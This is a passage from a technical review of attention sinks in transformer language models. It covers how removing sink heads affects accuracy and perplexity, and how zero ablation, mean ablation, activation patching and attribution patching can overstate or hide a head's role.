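For each score, the researchers varied the threshold and set the outputs of all heads that passed it to zero while the model answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They chose the heads anew for each input, so a head could be active on one question and silenced on the next. They then recorded the largest share of heads they could silence while accuracy stayed within 1 percent of the original. Averaged by model family, the shares were:

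| Family | Models | First-token score | Best of the other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 4 | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6 | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| All | 14 | 4.61% | 12.18% |

Average output length relative to the layer was the best score in 8 of the 14 models. The comparison favours the last column because it sets the best of eleven scores for each model against the first-token score alone. The first-token score was the best of all twelve in three models, including Qwen2.5-14B, where it identified 11.04 percent of heads and the best alternative identified 9.88 percent.

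The other scores also identified more removable heads on average in two further tests. They found 21.4 percent, against 10.0 percent for the first-token score, on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, and 14.5 percent against 6.9 percent on WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to. But results vary widely between models. On PIQA, the first-token score identified no removable heads in Llama-3.1-8B but 31.3 percent in its instruction-tuned version. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changes how the scores are distributed, so such a gap probably depends on where an uneven accuracy curve crosses the 1 percent threshold.

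High sink scores and short output vectors do not usually go together. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used each score to select about 10 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Apart from the layer-relative version of the first-token score, no score shared more than 19 percent of its selected heads with the first-token score. Two random selections would share about 10 percent. The comparison is limited because more than 90 percent of this model's heads pass the 0.3 threshold on short texts, so heads in the top tenth may differ little from many of the others.

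### Why the first-token score fails on OLMo-2

The first-token score works especially badly on OLMo-2, probably because the first token is often not the main sink. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that these models split their attention between the first token and a second sink later in the text. A head can then place nearly all its attention on sinks and still have a low score. In Qwen2.5-7B, the sink tends to be the second token, and the score also works poorly, with 1.25 percent of heads compared with 7.54 percent for the best alternative.

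The thresholds show that the score measures little in this case. To select 15 percent of the heads in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.077 on MMLU, so a head could count as inactive with only 8 percent of its attention on the first token. On PIQA, the threshold was 0.265. The heads selected on MMLU were mostly in later layers, including over 60 percent of the heads in layer 23, while those selected on PIQA included over half of the heads in layer 3. When heads were scored by layer-relative output length instead, the thresholds stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 on all three tests, and the selected heads were spread similarly across the layers.

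Text length probably contributes to the differences between tests. Each MMLU question came with five worked examples, about 3,000 tokens in total, and sink scores tend to be lower on texts that long. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small share of heads gave the first token more than 80 percent of their attention on samples of web text, many of which were shorter, but almost none did on MMLU.

The failure on OLMo-2 is thus evidence against using the first token as a stand-in for the sink. It does not show that OLMo-2's sink heads are active, and a score that added up the attention to all sinks might have identified more removable heads. The length of a head's output avoids this problem because it is small for any head in a no-op state, wherever its sink is. But it doesn't separate the sink's part of the output from the content's part, so a head that broadcasts a large constant vector looks active.

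Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested only tasks that a model can answer in one step. They warn that when a model writes a longer text, wrongly silencing a single head could spoil everything that follows.

### Removing heads for good

Researchers can also use sink scores to choose which heads to remove permanently. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) first removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured MMLU accuracy. Removing a head with a high sink score left accuracy close to the original in all three models. Removing heads with low scores had more varied effects and sometimes clearly reduced accuracy, especially in Gemma-3-4B. Sok and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's small number of heads, 272 compared with more than 1,000 in each of the other models.

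The pattern is clearest in the deeper layers, where sink scores are high and removing heads lowers accuracy very little. Early layers don't follow it. In Llama-3.1-8B, some early layers have high average sink scores, but removing their heads sometimes lowers accuracy. In the other two models, early layers have low scores, and removing their heads still has little effect.

Depth may therefore explain part of the relationship, because later layers are often easier to remove regardless of their attention patterns. Sok and colleagues provide some evidence on this by removing whole layers, including the feed-forward blocks. They compared removing layers in order of average sink score with removing them from the top down, sparing the first and last layers in both cases. With a quarter of the layers removed, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy was lower under the sink ranking (0.390) than from the top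 down (0.426). In the other three models, accuracy was higher under the sink ranking, for example 0.589 compared with 0.439 in Gemma-3-4B with an eighth of the layers removed. The sink score seems to carry some information beyond depth in those models, but not in Llama.

Sok and colleagues then removed the heads with the highest sink scores together, again sparing the first and last layers. They measured average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text:

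| Model | Heads removed | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 0.648 | 10.21 |
| | 12.5% | 0.641 | 11.27 |
| | 25% | 0.624 | 16.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.673 | 7.71 |
| | 12.5% | 0.669 | 11.25 |
| | 25% | 0.631 | 20.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.649 | 17.31 |
| | 12.5% | 0.643 | 19.87 |
| | 25% | 0.602 | 34.87 |

Whether the heads look expendable depends on the measure. Llama-3.1-8B keeps 94 percent of its average accuracy when a quarter of its heads are removed, but its perplexity rises to 2.7 times the original. Accuracy also falls much more on some tests than on others, from 0.653 to 0.524 on MMLU but only from 0.791 to 0.778 on PIQA.

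The contrast is sharper on tasks that require a written answer, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. Removing 12.5 percent of Qwen3-4B's heads lowers its GSM8K accuracy from 86.1 to 31.7 percent, but its average multiple-choice accuracy by less than one percentage point. Gemma-3-12B's GSM8K accuracy falls only from 71.5 to 66.7 percent. An error in one step can spoil all later ones, so a small disturbance could have a much larger effect on GSM8K than on a test where each question needs only one choice.

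Which ranking seems better for choosing heads to remove also depends on whether the pruned model is judged by perplexity or accuracy. Wanda-SP, an established pruning method, ranks components by the size of their weights and activations. At 25 percent removal, it leaves Llama-3.1-8B with a perplexity of 10.75, about half of what the sink ranking gives, but its average accuracy of 0.572 is lower than the sink ranking's.

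Sok and colleagues' results fit those of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, although their methods differed. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could silence 8.56 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, chosen by sink score, before MMLU accuracy fell by more than 1 percent. Sok and colleagues removed 12.5 percent, and MMLU accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.634.

### Similar sink scores, opposite effects

Removing single heads from a model that processes video, audio and text gave less uniform results. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* tested heads of Qwen2.5-Omni on AVHBench. This test checks whether a model wrongly reports seeing something because of the sound, or hearing something because of the picture. The paper reports six heads whose removal either improved or reduced accuracy:

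| Layer and head | Sink score | Change on questions about the picture | Change on questions about the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 3 | 0.755 | +0.88% | +0.48% |
| 18, 12 | 0.663 | +0.26% | +0.87% |
| 11, 6 | 0.700 | +0.62% | +0.09% |
| 24, 10 | 0.776 | −3.43% | −0.48% |
| 16, 14 | 0.877 | −2.55% | −0.13% |
| 14, 12 | 0.750 | −1.32% | −0.44% |

Head 3 of layer 15 and head 12 of layer 14 have nearly the same sink score, but removing one improved accuracy and removing the other reduced it. The head with the highest sink score in the table was among the most harmful to remove. If these effects are real, the sink score alone is not enough to conclude that a head is unimportant.

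The evidence is weak, however. The six heads illustrate both outcomes but are not a random sample, and among many heads some would show small gains and losses by chance. The paper gives no error bars, and the gains, all below 1 percent on each group of questions, could easily be noise. The largest losses are less likely to be noise, but they would need to be replicated on new questions.

Sok and colleagues found no comparable losses among high-scoring heads in their three language models. The difference may come from the input. A prompt with video and audio contains many tokens, so a head with a sink weight of 0.75 can still use the remaining quarter of its attention to collect information from many of them. The two studies also used different tests, and a head that matters for comparing sound and picture may not matter for MMLU.

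### Retraining BLOOM's sink heads

In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) disputes that sink heads are surplus capacity, as pruning studies often describe them. Schallon studied BLOOM, a family of language models that uses ALiBi instead of rotary position embedding. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between two tokens, at a rate that differs between heads. In four BLOOM models with 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters, between 31 and 44 percent of heads were "collapsed", Schallon's term for heads that give more than half of their attention to the first token.

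Most of the collapsed heads have high index numbers within their layer. Schallon attributes the collapse to the steepest distance penalties, but under the paper's own formula these heads have the smallest penalties. For head $h$ of $H$, counting from zero, the penalty per token of distance is $2^{-8(h+1)/H}$. In a layer with 16 heads, this is 0.71 for the first head and 0.004 for the last. Over a distance of 500 tokens, the first head's score for the BOS token falls by about 354, which rules out a sink, while the last head's score falls by only 2. The heads with sinks are therefore mostly those that can still attend to the first token from far away.

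The repair randomly reinitialises each collapsed head's query, key and value matrices and sets its part of the output matrix to zero, so the head contributes nothing at first. Training then updates only these heads. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Schallon treated 108 heads in a first round and 39 in a second. The number of heads classed as healthy rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. Further training without reinitialising the heads repaired none of them.

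"Healthy" here means mainly that a head gives no more than half of its attention to the first token, so the count does not show that the heads became useful. Perplexity improved from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training texts but worsened from 21.45 to 28.76 on twelve separate prompts. Schallon, who attributes the worsening to specialisation in the training texts, repeated the first round with general web text from the C4 collection. Perplexity then improved from 32.42 to 29.30 on other C4 texts but again worsened on the twelve prompts, to 29.59.

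A further experiment weakens the evidence linking these gains to sinks. Schallon repeated the first round with 18 more heads, 14 of them already healthy, and perplexity on the training texts dropped as low as 12.70 before rising again. Restarting healthy heads along with collapsed ones produced a larger gain, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from training many parameters on a small set of texts.

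The same experiment also happened to test how much the original heads contributed. Just after the restart, all 126 treated heads wrote nothing, as under zero ablation. These were a third of the model's heads, and most had strong sinks, yet perplexity on the training texts was only 13 percent higher than the intact model's (19.25 compared with 16.99).

Schallon and the pruning studies are therefore largely compatible. A head can contribute little to a finished model and still be able to learn something useful with more training. Only its present contribution matters for head attribution, and the BLOOM results suggest that many sink heads contribute little.

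### Why a vital token can have expendable heads

Deleting the BOS token can ruin the performance of a model trained with it, as Barbero and colleagues found, but removing one of the heads that attend to it often changes almost nothing. The two interventions have very different effects on a head's output. If a head has a sink weight of 0.95, a sink value of zero and a $c$ of length 1, removing the head takes away a vector of length 0.05, while removing the sink adds one of length 0.95.

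Removing the sink also affects every head at once. In a layer with 32 such heads whose outputs point in unrelated directions, the added vectors combine to a length of about 5.4, more than a hundred times the change from removing one head. The same happens in the other layers. The sink token can therefore be vital because it keeps the outputs of hundreds of heads small, even though few of those heads matter on a given text.

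An experiment in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* fits this account. The researchers set the largest entry of the sink's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy on a test of everyday video scenes fell from 54.1 to 48.6 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 51.7 to 37.8 percent in video-SALMONN2+. The paper concludes that the sink's key carries functional information. But accuracy would also fall if the key only drew attention away from the other tokens, since removing that effect would make the heads write their content parts at full strength.

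Some sink heads are important because they can switch between being active and dormant. One head in Llama 2 7B is active on code and dormant on prose, where it attends to the sink. Removing the head would do little harm on prose, but removing only the sink would cause the head to add output unsuited to the text.

Removing many sink heads together can still do harm. Each head may write a small but steady vector, and later layers may have adapted to the sum of these vectors. Removing one head would hardly change that sum, but removing a quarter of them could shift the input to every later layer. This would explain why removing single heads from Llama-3.1-8B mostly leaves accuracy unchanged, although removing a quarter of its heads nearly triples perplexity. The content parts of many heads could add up in the same way, so the increase in perplexity could come from losing the steady vectors,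 the content parts or both.

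## How ablation and patching can overstate or hide a head's role

A sink head's output combines a part that is nearly the same in every text with a part that depends on the text, so the result of ablating or patching the head depends heavily on what replaces that output. Zero ablation can overstate the head's role by including the effect of removing the constant part. Gradient methods and unsuitable prompts can hide the text-dependent part almost entirely.

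### One head under five interventions

Suppose a model has to distinguish two types of prompt, and one of its heads has a sink weight $a$ of 0.9 and a sink value $s$ of (0.5, 0). The renormalised average of the other tokens' values, $c$, is (0, 2) on type A and (0, −2) on type B. The head writes $a\,s + (1-a)\,c$, which is (0.45, 0.2) on type A and (0.45, −0.2) on type B. Only the second entry differs between the types, so it is the only part of the head's output that later layers can use to distinguish them.

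| Intervention | Output on type A | Output on type B | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.45, 0.2) | (0.45, −0.2) | 0 |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.49 |
| Mean ablation over both types | (0.45, 0) | (0.45, 0) | 0.20 |
| Resample ablation with the other type | (0.45, −0.2) | (0.45, 0.2) | 0.40 |
| Value zeroing | (0, 0.2) | (0, −0.2) | 0.45 |
| Score masking | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 1.86 |

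Zero ablation mostly removes the constant part of the head's output, which accounts for 84 percent of the output's squared length. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only the part that carries information. Resample ablation replaces the informative part with its opposite, so it changes the output twice as much as mean ablation does.

The last two interventions act on the sink inside the head. Value zeroing sets the sink's value vector to zero and leaves the attention weights unchanged, so it removes the constant and keeps the information. Score masking blocks attention to the sink before the softmax. The softmax then scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to one, which multiplies the content part by ten.

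These lengths don't measure effects on behaviour. Suppose a researcher measures the difference between the logits of two answers, and only the second entry influences it directly. Zero ablation and mean ablation then have the same direct effect, and value zeroing has none. The results diverge if later layers respond to the first entry, or if the researcher uses a measure that depends on it. For example, the first entry might raise the logits of both answers relative to all other words. Zero ablation would then lower the probability of the correct answer, even though the constant does not affect the choice between the two.

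Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, favours logit differences partly because they cancel out the effect of components that merely make names more likely. In prompts where the answer is either "John" or "Mary", such components raise both logits equally, so the difference stays the same. Nanda also found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 favours "John" by about 1, when the total logit difference was about 3. This bias cancels only when the difference is averaged over prompts in which each name is correct equally often.

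### A constant that later layers expect

A head can be essential to a behaviour without carrying any information about it. Suppose the head in the example writes only the constant (0.45, 0), and a different head writes the informative ±0.2. A later neuron adds the two entries, subtracts 0.4, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron outputs 0.25 on type A and 0 on type B. After zero ablation of the first head, it outputs 0 on both types, so the model can no longer distinguish them. The ablation makes the first head look as important as the one that supplies the information. Mean ablation of the first head changes nothing, because its output is already constant.

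*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when developers train a model to reason, states the difference formally. It writes a head's output as a mean over a reference dataset plus a deviation that depends on the input:

$$o_t(x) = \mu_t + \delta_t(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_t(x)$. The paper therefore treats a large zero-ablation effect only as evidence that the model depends on the head "under complete removal", not as a faithful estimate of what the head does on normal inputs.

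The mean can differ from the sink part. If three quarters of the prompts in the example are type A, the mean output is (0.45, 0.1). Mean ablation then lowers the second entry by 0.1 on type A and raises it by 0.3 on type B. If the dataset contains only type A, the mean equals the head's output and the ablation does nothing. Mean ablation can therefore hide a head that makes the same useful contribution on every prompt in the reference dataset.

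Some trained heads behave like constants. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) studied a model that learns to continue sequences of numbers. The heads in its first layer had almost no direct effect on the output, and after they were mean-ablated over 1,000 samples, the model's mean squared error was still only 0.0002. In the head the paper examined more closely, the combined value and output matrix had a low effective rank, which suggests the head writes in a single direction, like a bias term. The paper does not trace this bias to a sink, so it supports the general concern about zero ablation but not the claim that sinks cause the problem.

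Zero ablation has been a standard tool in research on attention heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) used it to remove heads one at a time and measure the effect on a model's loss. The reported results come from a "pattern-preserving" version, in which later heads keep the attention weights they had in the intact model. This prevents later heads from moving onto or off their sinks because the constant part of the removed head's output is missing, but it doesn't restore that constant in the vectors those heads pass on.

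Zero ablation and mean ablation gave very different results in an informal experiment on Gemma-2 2B. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the residual stream into many features, to measure a feature that responds to repeated words and phrases. Each of the 2,000 test sequences contained two tokens A and B, a short gap and then A again, so B was the natural continuation. Zero ablation of head 3 in layer 12 reduced the feature's activation by 57 percent, whereas mean ablation increased it by 7 percent. For three other heads in the layer, the changes were −12, −19 and about 0 percent under zero ablation and +1, +4 and +14 percent under mean ablation.

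The result suggests that the feature depends on head 3's average output and hardly at all on how that output varies. A sink with a large value vector could produce such an average, but the experiment did not measure attention to sinks or the length of their value vectors. The result also doesn't rule out a real role for the head. Every test sequence contained a repetition, so a head that writes the same vector whenever it detects one would contribute that vector to the mean. How much of the vector remains after mean ablation depends on whether the average also covers positions without a repetition. The experiment covered only one layer, and the effect sizes come from a single run.

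Removing one sink head hardly lowered MMLU accuracy in the tests by Sok and colleagues, which suggests that most sink heads don't write a constant that later layers need. However, accuracy changes only when the model chooses a different answer. Studies of individual circuits often measure logit differences or the activation of a feature, which respond to much smaller disturbances.

### Components that build the sink

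Removing a component that helps to create the sink affects every head that uses the sink. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), researchers removed the vector that the first layer's feed-forward block in LLaMA3 8B adds at the BOS token. The model then formed no sinks at any depth, and the vectors at different positions stayed more varied than usual. The paper's entropy measure, which is lower when a text's vectors concentrate in fewer directions, stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits, whereas it falls to 0.02 bits in the intact model.

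In the worked example, losing the sink changes the head's output from (0.45, 0.2) to (0, 2), and similar changes would occur in hundreds of heads at once, whatever the task. A researcher who tested only one task could mistake the feed-forward block for part of that task's circuit. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) also tests its selected heads on unrelated arithmetic problems, a control that a later section describes.

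Attention heads in the earliest layers can also help build the sink, because their output at the first position feeds the block that amplifies it. In Llama-style models, that block squares the input's component in one direction. If a head supplies 30 percent of this component at the first position, zeroing the head leaves 70 percent of the component and reduces the amplified values to 49 percent of normal. Normalisation would compensate for much of that loss, but removing a larger share of the component could leave the token without its distinctive key.

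This might explain why Sok and colleagues sometimes saw accuracy fall when they removed heads with high sink scores from early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show whether a head builds the sink or has some other early function. The effect of ablation also depends on the positions at which a researcher ablates the head. Replacing its output only at the last position, where the model gives its answer, cannot disturb the sink because it leaves the first token's vector intact.

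### Masking the sink and zeroing its value

Value zeroing and score masking both test whether a model needs its sink, but they change a head's output in different ways:

$$\Delta r_{\text{zero}} = -a\,s, \qquad \Delta r_{\text{mask}} = a\,(c - s)$$

Even if the sink's value is zero, masking the sink adds $a\,c$ to the head's output, which is the content that attention to the sink had suppressed. The damage from masking may come from this added content, which the intact head doesn't output, so a large effect doesn't show that the sink contributes a useful vector or that the head normally contributes much to the behaviour.

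In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the two interventions had very different effects on π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. The model generates 50 future actions at a time by gradually removing noise from them. The tokens for these actions attend to one another and to a prefix of a BOS token, the images and the instruction.

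The BOS token fits the usual description of a sink. In layer 1 (counting from zero), it receives 0.780 of the attention on average, compared with 0.012 for all image tokens and 0.112 for all language tokens. Its value vector in that layer has a length of 0.73, while the median lengths for image and language tokens are 12.50 and 6.19.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much each intervention changed the planned actions in 15 starting situations. They then counted how often the robot succeeded in 250 simulated attempts at five kitchen tasks:

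| Intervention on the BOS token | Median change in actions | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Score masking | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value zeroing | 0.238 | 140 |
| Value from another situation | 0.003 | 107 |

Replacing the BOS value with one from another situation hardly changed the actions, but zeroing it changed them a lot. For comparison, two normal runs on the same images with different starting noise differed by about 0.33. The BOS value acts as a constant that later computation depends on, though it carries almost no information about the situation. It had a large influence despite being a short vector. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* found that sink values in multimodal language models are also short overall, but their entries are not uniformly small.

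The constant also appears to have made the robot perform worse. Zeroing it raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 7.0 to 19.4), and by 6.0 points (0.2 to 11.8) in a second run. Zheng and colleagues don't know why, and they report the gain only for this version of the model. A component can therefore have a large effect under zero ablation even if it harms performance.

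They also measured the immediate change in the attention layers' output, which had an average length of 5.67 under masking and 2.96 under value zeroing. These averages exclude queries with almost all their attention on the BOS token, including about half of the queries in layer 1. In the final actions, masking had only about a seventh of the effect of value zeroing. Even so, the size of a change inside an attention layer evidently doesn't determine its effect on behaviour. Zheng and colleagues did not establish what happens between the change in the attention layer and the final action.

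This comparison can't show whether sinks make researchers misjudge individual heads, because the interventions changed the BOS token as a whole. The results may also not carry over to language models, where the tokens that produce the output cannot attend to later ones. But they show that a token with the usual signs of a sink can contribute a constant with a large effect. The effects on the robot's final actions also reversed the pattern seen with no-op-like sinks in vision transformers, where removing attention to the sink had the larger effect.

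### Prompts that differ in BOS or alignment

Activation patching works best if two prompts differ only in the feature under study. If one has a BOS token and the other doesn't, they may also differ in whether a sink exists. Suppose a model forms no sink when a researcher runs a type A prompt without a BOS token, and the head writes (0, 2). Copying this output into the same prompt with a BOS token changes the head's output from (0.45, 0.2) to (0, 2), exactly as score masking would. The head appears to have an effect, although both prompts have the same content and correct answer.

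Omitting the BOS token affects some models more than others. Peng and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-v0.3 loses nearly all its sinks without it. In Llama-3.1-8B, whichever token comes first becomes the sink instead, so the omission is less likely to be visible in the attention weights of later layers. The new sink's value can still differ somewhat from that of the BOS token.

Misaligned positions cause a similar problem when researchers copy the residual stream rather than a head's output. Copying the first token's vector from one prompt to a later position in another gives the second prompt another token with a sink's key. In the worked example, a second sink with the same score and value raises the combined sink weight from 0.90 to 0.95. The content part shrinks from ±0.2 to about ±0.11, although the text's values have not changed. If an ordinary token's vector replaces the first token's,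 the sink disappears and the content part grows tenfold.

In GPT-2, swapping the transformed position signals of the first two positions nearly removes the first token's sink, and Ran-Milo and colleagues report similar results for swaps between the first position and others. Full stops and line breaks sometimes become sinks in the middle of a text, so two prompts that start the same way can still have different sinks. If only one prompt contains an extra full stop, a patch may change where heads put their unneeded attention as well as the information of interest.

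Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used prompts that avoid these problems. Each prompt starts with a BOS token, and in one pair "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" matches "City: Beijing, Country: China" token by token. They define a component's contribution by replacing its activations only with those from the other prompt. This excludes zero and mean ablation, since these can insert values the model never produces.

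Patching between well-matched prompts can't show whether later layers need a value that is the same on both. In the worked example, the first entry is 0.45 on both types, so patching leaves it unchanged. A head that writes only this constant would show no effect under patching and a large one under zero ablation. Both results are correct, because patching tests what distinguishes the two prompts, while zero ablation tests whether the model can work without the head. Nanda similarly says that the prompts with John and Mary can reveal how the model decides which name to produce, but not how it recognises that a name should come next.

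### Saturated attention and misleading gradients

Gradient methods estimate the effect of a patch from the slope at the starting point. They can go badly wrong when a head has nearly all its attention on a sink, because a small change in its scores then has almost no effect. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, give a general formula for the effect of one attention score on a model's output. Applied to the average $r$ of the value vectors, with $z_j$ as the score of token $j$ after division by $\sqrt{d}$, it becomes

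$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_j} = A_j\,(v_j - r)$$

For the sink, $A_j$ is $a$ and $v_j$ is $s$. Substituting $r = a\,s + (1-a)\,c$ gives

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_1} = a\,(1-a)\,(s - c)$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ is at most 0.25 and approaches zero as the sink weight approaches 1. At a sink weight of 0.9 it is 0.09, so the derivative in the worked example is (0.045, −0.18). Now suppose that a patch lowers the sink's score until the sink weight is 0.1. The head's true output changes by $(0.1 - a)(s - c)$, but a linear estimate finds only part of this change:

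| Initial sink weight | $a(1-a)$ | Required fall in the score | Share of the true change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 4.4 | 49% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 6.8 | 8% |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 9.1 | 1% |

The estimate depends heavily on which prompt supplies the gradient. If the patch goes in the opposite direction, from a sink weight of 0.1 to 0.99, the estimate captures 69 percent of the change.

Attribution patching may miss the components that influence a sink head rather than the head itself. The estimate for the head's own output uses the actual difference between its outputs on the two prompts, so it includes any change in attention. The error affects estimates for the head's queries and keys, and for earlier components that act through them. For example, an early head might recognise computer code and cause a later head to move its attention away from the sink. Patching the early head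 would reveal this effect, but a gradient that passes through the later head's saturated attention could miss most of it. Franco and Crovella found signals in Gemma-2 2B that control attention to the sink through the query, which is the kind of influence that attribution patching is most likely to miss.

Kramár and colleagues observed errors of this kind in Pythia-12B. Using the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing, they compared how attribution patching and actual patching ranked each component. Attribution patching ranked some influential components very low, especially queries and keys. In many of these cases, patching changed the attention weights considerably, which suggests that saturation was responsible.

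Their correction calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses a linear approximation only for the rest of the model. For a query, the estimate becomes

$$\sum_k (A'_k - A_k)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_k}$$

where $A'_k$ is the attention weight on token $k$ after the patch and $m$ is the measure of behaviour. In the worked example, this recovers the full change in the head's output, because the output is linear in the weights. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra runs of the model. In the test on Pythia-12B, the correction removed most of the serious misses. The remaining estimate can still go wrong if a later head is also saturated.

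In an earlier test on GPT-2, Nanda found that attribution patching approximated the effects of queries and keys well. That test used a different model and different prompts, so the two results don't conflict. Nanda also expected the method to fail where an important attention weight starts close to zero or one. Neither study separates sinks from other tokens that receive nearly all of a head's attention. Sinks probably cause many of these errors, since they are the most common reason for attention weights near one, but the experiments don't show how many.

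Edin and colleagues identified a related problem that arises when several heavily attended tokens have similar values. Removing one has little effect, because the softmax transfers its weight to the others. In Llama-3.2 1B, removing the two largest attention scores together changed the output more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The analysis covered only tokens that contributed substantially to the output, which probably excludes most sinks with values close to zero.

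The same thing can happen in a model with two sinks, such as OLMo-2. Suppose the sink weight of 0.9 in the worked example is split equally between two tokens with the same value vector. Masking one of them multiplies the content part by only 1.8, whereas masking both multiplies it by 10. A researcher who masked only the first token could conclude that the head barely depends on sinks.

Edin and colleagues enlarge small gradients by recalculating the softmax with more evenly spread weights when they compute gradients, but the result doesn't reproduce the effect of any particular patch. The model's normal run is unchanged. Across seven language models, their full method, which includes two further changes, ranked important components and words more accurately than existing gradient methods did.

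### Heads that are dormant on the test prompts

Even exact patching can't reveal a function that neither prompt triggers. If the sink weight in the worked example rises to 0.99, the content part shrinks to ±0.02, and swapping outputs between types A and B changes the second entry by only 0.04. At a sink weight of 0.2, the same swap changes it by 3.2, eighty times as much. The head in Llama 2 7B that is active on code and dormant on prose would show a similar contrast.

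Some heads have more than one function, which makes it harder to choose prompts. Nanda describes a head in a small attention-only model that acts as an induction head in one part of a circuit for completing code documentation and attends to the previous token in another part. The head performs badly on repeated random tokens, the usual test for induction heads. A sink head with a clear function on one dataset can likewise have other functions that the dataset never triggers.

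A head may also become active only when another head fails. Nanda describes backup heads in GPT-2 that take over when ablation removes a head that normally copies a name. Ablating a backup head alone might have little effect, and ablating the main head could understate its normal contribution because the backup compensates. Nanda does not say where backup heads attend while inactive. If they attend to a sink, their high sink scores would make them look even more expendable.

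### How often sinks cause these errors

The equations show that sinks can lead researchers to rank a head too high or too low, and the experiments on Gemma-2, Pythia and the robot model each provide evidence for part of the problem. But the Gemma-2 experiment did not measure sinks, the Pythia experiment did not isolate them, and the robot experiment did not rank heads. None of these studies counts how often either error occurs.

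A direct count of false positives would start with heads that published studies rank as important, such as heads in known circuits, retrieval heads (which copy facts from long texts) and function-vector heads (which help a model carry out a task shown in a few examples). Researchers would measure each head's sink weight and sink value on the original prompts, then repeat the ablation, replacing the head's output with its average instead of zeros. A head whose effect disappeared would be a possible false positive, unless its average output already contained the function under study. False negatives would be harder to count, because researchers would also have to find texts on which the apparently unimportant heads become active.

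## Interventions that separate the sink's part from the content's part

Before the output matrix is applied, a head's output is $a\,s + (1-a)\,c$, where $a$ is the sink weight, $s$ is the sink value and $c$ is the average of the other tokens' values. Ablating the whole head changes all three at once. To find out which one matters, a researcher can first choose a better replacement for the whole output, then change one term at a time, and finally limit how far the change spreads to later layers.

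### Choosing a replacement for the output

The simplest form of mean ablation uses one average over all texts and positions. Position-wise mean ablation uses a separate average for each position, which suits sink heads better. If every text starts with a BOS token, the head's output at the first position never varies, so replacing it with its average changes nothing and cannot disturb the sink. A single average over all positions would overwrite that output.

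The sink weight also tends to fall as a text goes on, because the head spreads its attention over more tokens. A single average over all positions would make the sink part too small near the start and too large near the end.

When prompts are built from a template, replacing a head's output with its position-wise average doesn't remove all the content the head writes. If the fifth token is always a name, the average at that position keeps whatever the head writes about names in general. Resample ablation inserts the head's output from another text, so the inserted output is always one the model actually produces. The first position also stays unchanged if both texts start with a BOS token. However, the inserted output carries information about the other text.

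Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose choosing the constant that does the least damage:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; u),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $x$, $M(x; u)$ is its prediction when the constant $u$ replaces the component's output, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two predictions differ. No formula gives $u^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

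They argue that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes the information the component supplied about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also "spoof" later layers, either by making the model treat the input as a different one or by putting the model in a state that never occurred in training. Zero is a safe value only if the model has learned to treat it as "no information", for example through dropout, which sets random parts of a network to zero during training.

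Zero, mean and resample ablation all insert a value that doesn't depend on the current input, so they delete the same information. Optimal ablation inserts the constant with the lowest expected loss, so its effect is never larger than that of zero or mean ablation. Its effect is also never larger than that of resample ablation, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses for particular constants and can't be lower than the smallest of them. Li and Janson attribute the whole difference to spoofing.

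Even the mean may not be the best constant to substitute for a head's output, because later neurons can respond nonlinearly. Suppose a head writes (0.45, 0.2) on one type of prompt and (0.45, −0.2) on another, equally common type. A later neuron adds the two entries, subtracts 0.4, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its normal outputs are 0.25 and 0. The average squared error in its output is 0.031 under zero or resample ablation and 0.021 under mean ablation. The best constant makes the neuron output 0.125 on both types, which reduces the error to 0.016.

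Li and Janson tested single components of GPT-2 small on prompts like the earlier one about Mary and John going to the store. They also patched each component from a matched prompt with different names, a method they call counterfactual ablation and consider the best of the existing ones where suitable prompts exist:

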